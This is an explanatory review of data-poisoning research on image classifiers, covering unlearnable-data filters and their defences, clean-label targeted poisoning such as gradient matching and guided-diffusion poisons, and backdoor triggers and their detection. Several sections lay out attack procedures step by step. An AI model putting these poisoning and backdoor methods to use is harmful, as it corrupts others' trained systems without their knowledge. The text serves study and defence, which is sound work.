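Adversarial training probably fails mainly because the filters change pixels so much. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024) found in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* that the most altered pixel in a CUDA image changes by an average of 54% of the full range, compared with 3% for error-minimising noise. The adversarial training in the table used noise of up to 4/255, or 1.6%, which is too weak to hide such a large change. Stronger noise didn't help either. The CIFAR-10 network scored 32.85% with a bound of 8/255 and 19.32% with a bound of 16/255.

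Sadasivan and colleagues' results give little support to their claim that CUDA is effective even when the owner filters only part of the data. When they filtered 20% of the images, the network scored 93.28%, compared with 93.75% when trained on the clean 80% alone. When they filtered 80%, it scored 85.61%, compared with 84.30% when trained on only the clean images. As with most unlearnable noise, adding the altered images to the clean ones changes the victim's accuracy only slightly.

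### Sharpening the images again

Sadasivan and colleagues argued that a victim can't reverse the blur without the secret filters or the original images. When they trained the network against filters meant to reverse the blur, its accuracy reached 46.21% at most. Kim and Sandoval-Segura showed that a victim can reach much higher accuracy without recovering the filters.

The first step is sharpening. A sharpening kernel has a large positive weight in the centre and negative weights around it. Here the centre weight is 2.5 and the four weights around it are −0.375 each. The weights add up to 1, so areas of uniform brightness stay the same. On the earlier ramp of 0, 30, 60, 90, the kernel gives about −11, 30, 60, 101 before clipping, which increases the contrast across the edge. Kim and Sandoval-Segura varied the weights at random around these values, so that images of the same class were no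 longer all processed in exactly the same way.

The second step removes fine detail using the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. For CIFAR-10, this step kept the lowest 30% of frequencies in each direction, roughly 10 × 10 of the 32 × 32 patterns, and rebuilt the image from those.

| Treatment of the CUDA images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
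|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.25% | 17.33% | 2.68% |
| Random sharpening | 29.01% | 27.27% | 6.34% |
| Frequency filtering | 37.48% | 21.06% | 40.84% |
| Fixed sharpening and frequency filtering | 72.60% | 50.87% | 42.58% |
| Random sharpening and frequency filtering | 78.53% | 53.33% | 43.08% |
| Clean images, no treatment | 94.34% | 74.41% | 81.76% |

On CIFAR-10, the full treatment recovers 78% of the accuracy lost to CUDA. Neither step recovers much there without the other, and the randomness adds only six points. On ImageNet-100, the treatment recovers about half the lost accuracy, nearly all of it through frequency filtering, and ends only about four points above adversarial training.

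The victim must suspect that someone has filtered the data, but doesn't need the key, the filters or any original images. The victim must also choose how much detail to keep. The best share was 30–40% for the small CIFAR images and 5% for ImageNet-100. Finding it requires some clean labelled images to test on, as early stopping does.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples*, describe a way to check whether images have been filtered. They noticed that filtered images tend to be darker along their borders, probably because the software treats the missing pixels beyond the border as black. A simple classifier given only the brightness of the four borders distinguished filtered images from other kinds of unlearnable data with 88–91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on a set of 20 ImageNet classes. An owner could probably remove this clue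 by extending each image beyond its border before filtering.

Their defence, COIN, replaces each pixel with a blend of four neighbouring pixels at a random distance of up to about two pixels. This gives every image its own random distortion on top of the class filter. COIN raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 26.49% to 71.90% on CIFAR-10. It also raised accuracy from about 40% to 75% against two new attacks that Li and colleagues designed, which blur only horizontally or only vertically. But on ImageNet-100, which has larger images, it reached 37.80% against CUDA, no better than adversarial training. Even with the best of these defences, a model trained on CUDA-filtered images of that size is about half as accurate as one trained on clean images.

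### A blur with an imperfect repair

In *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2026) aim to make CUDA's images clearer and its poison stronger. In analysing CUDA, they stress the position of the large weight in each class's filter. When that weight is off-centre, the whole image shifts slightly, and two classes with 9×9 filters have only a 1 in 81 chance of having it in the same position. They argue that the shifts and blur patterns together tie what the network learns about a class to that class's filter.

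Their method, IRP, works as follows:

1. Blur all the images of a class with a CUDA filter.
2. Find the second filter that best predicts each original pixel from the blurred pixels around it, by minimising the squared error over the whole class.
3. Apply this second filter to the blurred images.

The repair can't be perfect, and its remaining errors form a pattern specific to the class. IRP's ImageNet-100 pictures stayed closer to the originals than CUDA's, scoring 0.775 versus 0.561 on a standard similarity scale where 1 means identical. Random filters of the same size did less damage than IRP, so filter size alone doesn't explain the extra strength.

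| Training on CIFAR-10 | CUDA | IRP |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 21.89% | 10.39% |
| Adversarial training | 48.58% | 32.21% |
| Greyscale and JPEG compression | 21.94% | 29.42% |
| COIN | 71.90% | 53.32% |
| Purification with a diffusion model | 55.93% | 54.78% |

IRP also lowered accuracy more than CUDA when the victim used self-supervised learning. In this method, a network first learns from images without labels, and the victim then trains a final layer using labels. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 9.30% with IRP, 26.12% with CUDA and 70.96% with clean images.

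Huang and colleagues did not test sharpening combined with frequency filtering. IRP should be easier to filter out than CUDA because it leaves more of its trace in fine detail. But JPEG compression also removes fine detail, and using it with greyscale conversion raised accuracy only to 29%. The 29% result doesn't rule out that sharpening and frequency filtering would work together, since frequency filtering alone also did little against CUDA on CIFAR-10.

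Results for the same defence also differ between papers. Li and colleagues measured 30.67% for one purification method against CUDA, while Huang and colleagues measured 55.93%.

### Noise that a filter can recognise

The same arithmetic can produce noise that stays within a tight bound. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, published by Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues in 2022, a year before CUDA, used noise in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and starting values of 4 and 8, the next values are 6, 7 and 6.5.

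Sliding the filter (−0.5, −0.5, 1) along this sequence always gives zero, because the filter subtracts the value that the rule predicts from the actual value. On 4, 8, 6 it gives −2 − 4 + 6 = 0, and it also gives 0 on 8, 6, 7 and on 6, 7, 6.5. Under the same rule, a sequence that starts with 10 and 2 continues 6, 4, 5, and the filter still returns zero. Under another rule, with weights of 0.2 for the older value and 0.8 for the newer one, 4 and 8 lead to 7.2, and the filter returns 1.2.

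A single convolutional layer can therefore pick out the rule if it contains the matching filter for each class. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the weights of a three-layer network by hand and showed that it classified such noise perfectly. The network has to detect which filter's response is close to zero, regardless of whether the other responses are positive or negative. A linear classifier can't do this, which probably explains why Zhu and colleagues found that linear classifiers separated images with this noise poorly.

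For images, the rule works in two dimensions. The method fills the first two rows and columns with random numbers, then slides a 3×3 window across the image and uses a set of weights to compute the last value in each window from the other eight. It then discards the random border and scales the rest. The weights depend on the class and colour channel. The random numbers are different for each image, so a victim can't recover the noise by averaging the images of a class.

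The method needs neither a surrogate nor the rest of the dataset, and an owner can reuse the weights. The same ten sets of weights lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 93.62% to 11.75% on CIFAR-10, from 96.40% to 6.77% on SVHN and from 83.65% to 11.65% on STL-10, another set of photographs. If the noise were spread evenly, it would change each value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 4.6/255. Noise at half that strength still lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 14.28%. The noise also lowered a vision transformer's accuracy to 19.66%, although Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had designed it with convolution in mind.

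Autoregressive noise can lower a classifier's accuracy even when the victim has some clean images. A network trained on only 5% of CIFAR-10, all of it clean, reached 74.97% accuracy. Adding the other 95% with the noise lowered this to 62.69% on average, with large differences between runs. When the clean share was 40%, adding the rest with the noise lowered accuracy by about three points.

Defences that fail against CUDA often work against autoregressive noise, whereas COIN works against CUDA but not against autoregressive noise. Wang and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

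| Defence | Autoregressive noise | CUDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.68% | 25.48% |
| Adversarial training | 83.80% | 49.32% |
| JPEG compression | 81.33% | 43.31% |
| Purification with a diffusion model | 87.16% | 34.18% |
| COIN | 33.67% | 72.02% |

A victim who doesn't know which kind of poison the data contains could easily choose the wrong defence. Cai and colleagues want their generator's noise to remain effective when images lose fine detail, so they delete a random band of frequencies from the altered images at each training step. This prevents the noise from depending on any one band.

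### Photo filters as triggers

A filter can also serve as the trigger for a backdoor. The attacker applies the filter to some training images and gives them a chosen label, and the classifier later gives that label to other images with the filter's look. In *TOP*, Huster and Ekwedike (2021) studied classifiers with filter triggers, including the Instagram filter Gotham.

One detector tests whether a finished classifier has a backdoor, using only the classifier and a few clean images. It searches for a change that alters the classifier's answer for one image, then applies that change to other images and counts how many switch to the same class. In a backdoored classifier, the search tends to find a change that works like the trigger and therefore switches many images.

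The search must limit the size of the change, and the usual limit on each pixel suits photo filters badly. A tight limit excludes the trigger, while a loose one allows a vast number of unrelated changes. Huster and Ekwedike therefore limited the weights of a kernel w instead, and called the result an adversarial filter:

choose w to maximise L(f(x + w ∗ x), y), with ‖w‖ ≤ ε.

Here ∗ is convolution, f is the classifier, y is its answer for the unaltered image x, and ‖w‖ measures the size of the weights. If the centre weight is 0.3 and the others are zero, every pixel becomes 30% brighter. A pixel at 150 rises by 45 levels, far more than the usual bound of 8. But the search is narrow, since even a 9×9 kernel has only 81 weights, while a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values.

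*Almost for Free* (2026) uses the same term for an attack on trained classifiers, which doesn't change the training data. The attacker optimises a kernel to produce adversarial examples. The kernel has so few weights that a few images are enough to train it. Adding the outputs of several kernels would gain nothing, because one kernel with the summed weights gives the same result.

Huster and Ekwedike tested their detector on ten CIFAR-10 classifiers, five of which had a backdoor triggered by the Gotham image filter. When the detector used only adversarial filters, it scored a backdoored classifier higher than a clean one 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 84% when they added a search for large changes to a few pixels.

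The combined detector was also tested on TrojAI, a much larger benchmark from the US research agency IARPA, whose classifiers recognise artificial traffic signs. In the benchmark's second round, the detector scored 86% on photo-filter triggers and 89% on polygon-shaped triggers. In the third, it scored 79% and 90%. It typically scored about 75% when calibrated on one round and tested on another.

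## How can a few generated images make a classifier give a chosen answer?

An attacker who uses a photo filter as a trigger has to apply it to every test image. Targeted poisoning suits an attacker who can't alter the test image. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an attacker who wants a luggage-screening classifier to judge one particular bag safe and can slightly alter a few of its training pictures. Someone who checks those pictures finds nothing wrong with their labels, and the trained classifier makes a mistake only on that bag.

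If nobody checked the labels, the attacker could add a picture of the bag labelled "safe", and the classifier would learn to give that answer. Clean-label attacks instead use correctly labelled pictures that have nearly the same effect on training as the mislabelled one.

### Colliding with the target

A network's last layer classifies an image only from the features that the earlier layers extract. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, exploited this with a method called feature collision. Suppose the target is a photograph of a fish, and the attacker wants the classifier to call it a dog. The attacker takes a photograph of a dog, the base image b, and solves

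choose p to minimise ‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖².

Here p is the poison, t is the target, f computes the features, and β sets how closely the poison must resemble the base image. A person sees the poison as a dog and labels it "dog", but its features are almost the same as those of the target, a fish. To fit that label, training has to move the last layer's boundary past the poison, which usually puts the nearby target on the dog side as well.

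Shafahi and colleagues tried this on Inception-v3, retraining only the last layer on about 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. They attacked each of 1,099 test images with a single poison, and every attack succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The task was unusually easy to attack because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could fit every image, including the poison. In *SAGE* (2026), which describes a defence, feature collision with 500 poisons succeeded in only 15–35% of trials on a pretrained network that the victim adapted to CIFAR-10.

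Feature collision also depends on the network's features staying fixed during training. In the dog and fish test, the poison rotated the last layer's decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees. When Shafahi and colleagues let all the layers of a smaller network train, the boundary hardly moved. Instead, the early layers changed, which moved the poison's features back to its own class and away from the target's. To counter this, they blended a faint copy of the target into each of about 50 poisons, and the attack succeeded at most 60% of the time.

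The attacker must also know how the victim computes features, since two images with similar features in one network may have very different features in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses this by making poisons against several networks at once. A later method, Bullseye Polytope, surrounds the target with poisons in feature space so that the target lies near their centre. In the *SAGE* tests, this method succeeded in 95–100% of trials on the pretrained network. When Geiping and colleagues applied its objective to a ResNet-18 trained from a random start, the attack succeeded 3.75% of the time.

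### Matching the gradient

Geiping and colleagues worked with the gradient of the whole network instead of the features in one layer. Let a be the gradient of the loss on the target paired with the attacker's label. A victim who trained on that mislabelled target would move the parameters in the direction −a. The attacker looks for correctly labelled poisons whose combined gradient g points the same way as a, by minimising

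matching loss = 1 − (a · g) / (‖a‖ ‖g‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose a network has two parameters, the gradient a of the attacker's loss is (3, 4), and the gradient g of the training loss on the poison is (4, 3). Their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and each has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the matching loss is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. With a step size of 0.01, one training step on the mislabelled target would lower the attacker's loss by about 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. A step on the poison would lower it by about 0.01 × 24 = 0.24, even though every poison label is correct.

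The cosine ignores length. A poison gradient of (0.4, 0.3) has the same matching loss of 0.04, but a step along it helps the attacker only a tenth as much. Geiping and colleagues accepted this because gradients change so much in length during training that no poison could match the target's gradient exactly throughout. The loss also depends only on the poisons' combined gradient. Two poisons with gradients (7, 1) and (−1, 7) add up to (6, 8), which points in the same direction as (3, 4), although each poison alone has a matching loss of 0.29.

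The attack works as follows:

1. Train or download a clean classifier and keep its parameters fixed.
2. Pick some training images from the class the attacker wants the target to receive, and add a small random perturbation to each.
3. Shift, crop and perhaps flip each image at random, and compute the matching loss.
4. Adjust the perturbations along the gradient that lowers this loss, and bring any pixel that exceeds the perturbation bound back within it.
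5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 250 times.
6. Run steps 2 to 5 eight times from different random perturbations, and keep the set of poisons with the lowest loss.

The attacker does not simulate the victim's training, which removes the compute-heavy part of the two-level problem. The attacker needs only the target and the images to be poisoned, not the rest of the training set.

The attack's weakness is that the poisons are fitted to one set of parameters, while the victim's model starts from random ones and passes through thousands of others during training. Geiping and colleagues proved that ordinary training on the poisoned dataset lowers the attacker's loss at each step, provided that the steps are small enough and the full training gradient stays aligned with *a*. The attack doesn't guarantee this alignment, and even with it the loss may not fall far enough to change the classifier's answer.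 When they measured the alignment during the training of a ResNet-18, it stayed positive on average to the end with poisoned data, but turned negative after an early phase with clean data.

### How well gradient matching works

Geiping and colleagues usually tested ten random pairs of a target and a wrong class, training eight new victim models for each. On CIFAR-10 they altered 500 images, 1% of the training set, by at most 16/255. The attack always succeeded when neither the attack nor the victim's training used image augmentation. When only the victim's training used it, the attack succeeded 32.5% of the time, and including the random changes from step 3 in the attack raised this to 91.25%.

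In a comparison on ResNet-18 with the same budget and bound, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, MetaPoison 42.5% and feature collision 1.25%. MetaPoison, an earlier attack that simulates a few steps of the victim's training, was also far slower. Geiping and colleagues estimated that it would need more than 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, while gradient matching took less than four hours. Gradient matching succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on ImageNet when 0.05% of the training images were changed by at most 8/255.

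Poisons made against one network design worked less well on others. On a benchmark of 100 fixed cases, with 500 poisons and perturbations of up to 8/255, poisons made against a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on new ResNet-18s, 36% on MobileNet-V2s and 8% on VGG-11s. Using two surrogates of each design raised the VGG-11 figure to 35% without weakening the attack on the others. Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet, with larger perturbations of up to 32/255, to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains classifiers without revealing their design. For the one target they tried, the attacker's label was among the top five answers in all five runs but the top answer in only one.

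Later results for gradient matching vary widely. It succeeded in 35% of 100 tests in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025). *SAGE* reported 75% success on ResNet-18, compared with 45% in the benchmark, using the same 500 poisons and 8/255 bound. The 75% figure comes from only 20 trials, and longer training of the victim models may also have raised it.

### Some targets are much easier than others

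The choice of targets can explain part of this variation. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to try to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 airplane pictures classified as each of the nine other classes. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the average success rate was 79%. But 59% of the 900 combinations of picture and class succeeded against all eight victim models, while 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

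Xu and colleagues looked for a way to tell easy targets from hard ones without attacking them. They trained 100 clean networks from different random starts and recorded how often the networks classified each test image correctly throughout training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 airplanes that the networks classified correctly most often, and 94% of the time on the 50 they classified correctly least often.

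A network's final confidence is a poor substitute for this record. In one test of making airplanes classify as birds, final confidence averaged above 99.8% for both the easy and hard targets, yet the attack succeeded on 91% of the easy ones and 47% of the hard ones. The record is most useful for the easiest and hardest targets. Among 200 airplanes picked at random, its correlation with success was only −0.14, and it did not consistently predict success on TinyImageNet.

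Success rates differ widely between targets when the attacker has few poisoned images. With 50 poisoned CIFAR-10 images instead of 500, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of the easy pictures of dogs and 26% of the hard ones. An average over a handful of targets therefore depends heavily on which targets the researchers happened to pick.

### Why the starting image matters

In gradient matching, the attacker normally starts from randomly chosen images and may change them only slightly. If an image's gradient points in an unhelpful direction, a small perturbation may not turn it far enough. For example, if the perturbation bound allows the attacker to turn a gradient by 30 degrees, a gradient that starts at right angles to the attacker's ends up 60 degrees away, with a matching loss of 0.5. One that starts 40 degrees away ends up 10 degrees away, with a loss of about 0.015.

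Each poison has to contribute more in an attack that uses 50 than in one that uses 500, where some can be weak. In earlier work on backdoors, Souri and others found that some starting images make far better poisons than others, and picked those with the largest gradients from the existing data. Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) instead generated starting images for this purpose in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*.

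### Guided Diffusion Poisoning

A diffusion model is a generator that learns to remove noise. During its training, the computer mixes a real image x₀ with random noise n to give

x = √α · x₀ + √(1 − α) · n,

where α falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise increases. The network learns to estimate n from x. To make a new image, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. At every stage, its noise estimate n̂ also gives a preview of the finished image, (x − √(1 − α) · n̂)/√α.

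The attacker steers this process with guidance, which means computing a loss on the preview and adding its gradient with respect to x, multiplied by a strength s, to the noise estimate. For a pixel with x = 0.7, α = 0.64 and n̂ = 0.5, the preview is (0.7 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.5. If the gradient for that pixel is 2, a brighter pixel would raise the loss. With s = 0.05, the noise estimate becomes 0.6 and the preview drops to 0.425, which is a move in the direction that lowers the loss.

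Souri and colleagues' attack has three stages.

The diffusion model generates images of the class that the attacker wants the target to receive. It is guided by an ordinary classifier's loss, which keeps each image recognisable as that class, and by the matching loss at a very low strength. The strength must be low because, as Geiping and colleagues point out, the poison that matches best when nothing limits its appearance is the target itself. Strong guidance would therefore turn the image into one of the target's true class and make its label wrong. Even weak guidance leaves visible traces. Generated birds, for example, tend to take on the colours of the target picture.

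The attacker refines the generated images with gradient matching, within the usual perturbation bound. This bound offers less protection than it does against altered photographs. It limits how far the poison can move from the generated image, but the attacker has already shaped that image to suit the attack, and a defender has no original to compare it with.

Diffusion starts from random noise, so some candidates turn out poorly. The attacker therefore generates more images than the poison budget allows and keeps those with the lowest matching loss. These replace randomly chosen training images of the same class.

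To guide image generation, Souri and colleagues matched each image's gradient separately instead of matching the combined gradient, and found that this improved image quality. Separate matching also suits the selection stage, which scores candidates one by one. Under a combined measure, the poisons with gradients (7, 1) and (−1, 7) would score very well together, but keeping only one of them would lose most of the benefit.

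### What the generated images added

The victims were ResNet-18s trained from scratch, and the surrogates had the same design.

| Images and perturbation bound | Poisons | Gradient matching from random images | Guided Diffusion Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50 | 0% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 12/255 | 50 | 0% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 25 | 0% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 50 | 20% | 70% |
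| ImageNet, 8/255 | 50 | 0% | 40% |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 100 | 10% | 50% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | 100 | 20% | 80% |

Fifty images are 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and 100 images are about 0.008% of ImageNet's. The ImageNet share is less remarkable than it looks because all the poisons belong to one class. A class there has only about 1,250 training images on average, so 100 poisons replace about 8% of it. In CIFAR-10, 50 poisons replace 1% of a class.

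The poison did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, which was 92.08% for clean CIFAR-10 classifiers and 92.16% for poisoned ones. On a six-layer network, with 200 poisons and a looser bound of 32/255, generated images also raised the success rates of two older attacks, feature collision from 10% to 30% and Bullseye Polytope from 20% to 60%. Souri and colleagues applied the same idea to backdoors and report that targeted attacks still succeeded 40–50% of the time against three defences.

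Each of these rates is an average over only ten random pairs of a target and a wrong class. If each pair counts as one trial, 70% against 20% means seven successes against two. If the methods were equally good, a gap that large would still appear by chance in about 7% of such experiments. Because targets differ so much, the ten pairs could also be unusually easy or hard. Guided diffusion did better in all eight rows, which is more persuasive than the result in any single row.

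The tests don't show which stage produced the gain, because the attack from random images lacked both the generated starting points and the surplus of candidates to choose from. Souri and colleagues did not test an attack that runs gradient matching on thousands of ordinary photographs and keeps the best 50, with no diffusion model. Selection may therefore account for part of the improvement.

The attack was weaker when the victim's design differed from the surrogate's. With 50 CIFAR-10 poisons made against a ResNet-18, the success rate fell from 70% to 37.5% when the victim was a ResNet-34, a closely related design. Gradient matching from random images succeeded 20% of the time on ResNet-34. On MobileNet-V2, which is less closely related, 100 generated poisons succeeded 13.75% of the time, and ordinary gradient matching never succeeded.

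### Do the labels still look right?

An attacker who generates images from scratch could easily produce images that don't match their labels. Souri and colleagues checked for this by mixing 500 generated images with 500 natural CIFAR-10 images, 50 per class in each set, and asking annotators who didn't know which were generated to sort them into the ten classes. The annotators classified 96.8% of the generated images correctly, compared with 93% of the natural ones.

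The generated images may have been easier to label because a classifier had guided each one towards its class, while CIFAR-10 contains many small, unclear photographs. The study supports the claim that the labels are correct, but it used images from the first stage, before refinement added perturbations of up to 16/255. The annotators also only had to name the class, so someone looking for signs of generation or tampering might spot the poison more often.

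### What the attack costs, and whether later work avoids it

Souri and colleagues acknowledge three limitations. The attacker needs a diffusion model trained on the same kind of data as the victim's classifier, which requires the victim's training set or a large part of it. Guided generation is slow, and the selection stage discards many of the generated poisons. They suggest that a general text-to-image model with suitable prompts might replace the specialised one, and that a more reliable search might make selection unnecessary, but they tested neither idea.

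Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, avoid the diffusion model by choosing existing images instead of generating new ones. They rely on influence functions, which estimate how a change to one training example would alter the trained parameters. If an image z changes by δ, the parameters move by about

Δθ ≈ −(1/n) · H⁻¹ · [∇z∇θL] · δ,

where n is the number of training examples and H is the matrix of second derivatives from the two-level problem. Rosser and colleagues replaced H with an approximation that treats each layer separately. They used it first to find the 100 images, out of 45,000 in CIFAR-10, with the most influence on the target's classification, and then to calculate how to change their pixels.

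Rosser and colleagues ran 2,000 attacks on a small ResNet, trying all ten classes as the chosen answer for each of 200 images. The classifier gave the chosen class in 10% of cases before the attack and 37% after. The initial 10% were the cases where the chosen class was already the classifier's answer. Excluding those, the attack changed the answer to the chosen class about 30% of the time.

This method isn't yet a lower-compute equivalent of guided diffusion. The victim model had already trained on clean data for nine passes and saw the poison only in the tenth, whereas Souri and colleagues' victims trained on poison from the start. The stated perturbation bound was 1.0, far looser than 16/255 (about 0.06), although the search took only 50 steps of 0.001. The attack transferred poorly between network designs, and in most comparisons it had less effect than inserting 100 mislabelled copies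 of the target. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) adds that the method reliably changes behaviour only in image classifiers, and that its effects on language models fade with longer training.

The evidence for gains from guided diffusion appears to come from Souri and colleagues' own experiments. *SAGE* tested gradient matching, feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, as did Xu and colleagues, but neither tested poisons made with a diffusion model. A convincing replication would need to test many more than ten pairs and report results separately for easy and hard targets.

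## How do generated triggers plant a hidden response?

A backdoor, unlike targeted poisoning, works on any input that carries the trigger. In the standard version, BadNets (2017), the attacker stamps a small pattern in a corner of randomly chosen training images and labels them all with a target class, such as "airplane". The trained classifier then outputs "airplane" for any image that contains the pattern.

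### How a backdoor forms

Suppose one poison is a photograph of a cat with the trigger in its corner and the label "airplane". The loss on this image is high at first. Training can lower it by making the classifier associate either the cat's features or the trigger with airplanes. Associating the cat's features with airplanes would raise the loss on thousands of correctly labelled cats, but associating the trigger with airplanes would not, because no correctly labelled image carries the trigger.

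Researchers judge a backdoor by two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger:

Pr[f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t],

where f is the classifier, T adds the trigger to image x, t is the target class and y is the true class. The other number, clean accuracy, is the accuracy on unaltered test images. If it falls noticeably, the owner may look for the cause.

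Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, reproduced BadNets on CIFAR-10 and found that about 75 poisons among 50,000 training images were enough for the attack to work. Its weakness is that the poisons have wrong labels, which makes them easier to spot. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set with 100 poisons by loss. Someone who looked through the 300 images with the highest loss would have found more than 20 of the poisons, all visibly mislabelled.

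### Why a correctly labelled trigger teaches little

Stamping the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class hardly works. Even when Turner and colleagues stamped 1,250 of the 5,000 images in a class, the attack's success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

A simplified calculation shows why. Let d be the logit for "airplane" minus the highest other logit, and ignore the remaining classes, so that the probability of "airplane" is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Suppose the trigger adds an amount w to d. The gradient of the loss −ln p with respect to w is −(1 − p), so each training step increases w in proportion to 1 − p. For a cat mislabelled as an airplane, with d = −4, 1 − p is 0.982. For an airplane the network already recognises, with d = 4, it is 0.018, about 55 times smaller, so training on that image barely strengthens the response to the trigger.

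The attacker therefore has to make the airplane hard to recognise without making its label look wrong. This lowers the network's confidence, which was the goal of the calibration attacks but is a means of poisoning here. The network learns more from the trigger when it is less confident about the rest of the picture during training.

Turner and colleagues tried two ways of doing this before adding the trigger.

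The first uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator turns short lists of numbers, called codes, into realistic images. The attacker searches for the code z₁ that best reproduces the airplane and the code z₂ that best reproduces an image from another class, then generates

G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂).

With τ = 0 the result is a copy of the airplane, and a larger τ moves it towards the other image. Turner and colleagues chose τ = 0.2, as larger values made the labels less plausible.

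The second method uses PGD to alter the airplane image so that an independently trained classifier's loss on it rises. It limits the overall size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) to 300 on the 0–255 scale. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is a change of about 5.4 per value.

The perturbations worked better than GAN interpolation. With 75 poisons, their success rate passed 50% for half the classes, while the plain trigger was ineffective with fewer than 300. *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry), an earlier version of the work, reports a stronger result for airplanes, with a success rate over 70% using 75 poisons, compared with nearly zero for the plain trigger. But that result required perturbations at least twice as large, and a few of the resulting images looked mislabelled. GAN interpolation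 also beat the plain trigger, most clearly with 75 or 300 poisons, but for deer it gave no benefit until τ reached 0.2.

Clean accuracy stayed at about 87%, or 92% when the victim augmented its images. It fell by up to ten percentage points when the attacker poisoned every image in the target class, because the network then relied completely on the trigger and failed to recognise the class without it.

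### Why blurring the picture is not enough

Both methods make an image hard to classify, so that difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap between them. Turner and colleagues point out that at test time, a successful trigger must make the classifier choose the target class even when the image clearly shows something else, not only when the image is ambiguous.

Extending the earlier calculation shows this. The extension assumes that the network learns nothing new from the altered pictures themselves, and that training strengthens the trigger until each poison reaches 98% confidence (d = 4). The last column applies the strengthened trigger to a clear test image of a cat, whose d is −6.

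| Poisoned airplane | d without the trigger | Trigger strength needed | Probability of "airplane" for the marked cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Blurred, with no clear features | 0 | 4 | 12% |
| Perturbed to look like another class | −4 | 8 | 88% |

An interpolated image tends to be blurry. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, so the trigger has to become strong enough to outweigh them.

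Two further tests by Turner and colleagues fit this account. Adding a little random noise to the poisons strengthened the attack, but adding a lot weakened it, presumably because very noisy images have no clear features, so the network doesn't learn to follow the trigger over other features. The loss on poisons with the trigger removed also stayed high throughout training, so the network was classifying these images by the trigger and not by what they showed.

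The attacker can also make the trigger faint. A pattern that shifted pixels by only 16 levels failed with 75 poisoned images but worked with 300. Using the pattern at full strength at test time then raised the success rate to nearly 100% for every class where the faint version had passed 20%. Augmenting the training data with random crops and flips defeated a trigger in one corner, but it strengthened the attack when the trigger was copied into all four corners. Turner and colleagues suspect that augmentation made the learning task harder, which made the network rely more on the trigger.

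### Generators trained together with the victim

In these attacks, the trigger is a fixed pattern that a person designed. Other researchers have trained generators to produce triggers, and several of their attacks require much more control than poisoning does.

Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced the Backdoor Generating Network. It turns random numbers into a small square patch, which the attacker places at one of several positions. The attacker trains it jointly with the victim:

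1. Measure the victim's loss on clean images.
2. Generate a new patch for each image, add it, and measure the loss with the attacker's label.
3. Update the victim to lower both losses, and the generator to lower the second.

A conditional version also receives the target class, so one generator can make patches for every class. On CIFAR-10 the patches succeeded almost 100% of the time, and clean accuracy was 92%, compared with 92.4% for a clean network. (Salem and colleagues counted all test images, including those already in the target class. A clean classifier would score about 10% by that count.)

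Patches of random noise, made without a generator, worked just as well, so the generator was not responsible for this success rate. Position probably helped the victim classifier recognise the patches, since with several target classes each class had its own region of the image. The conditional generator removed the need for separate regions, but even its attack became much weaker when the patch could appear anywhere.

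This method doesn't strictly require the attacker to control training. Salem and colleagues used generators they had trained on CIFAR-10 to poison about 10% of MNIST, then let the victim train normally. The attack succeeded 100% of the time. However, MNIST is an easy test, and random patches also work when the attacker only poisons the data.

The generator in Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, takes the image as its input and makes a trigger for that image only. Left to itself, such a generator settles on one trigger for everything, which is the easiest solution. Nguyen and Tran prevented this with a diversity loss,

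‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖,

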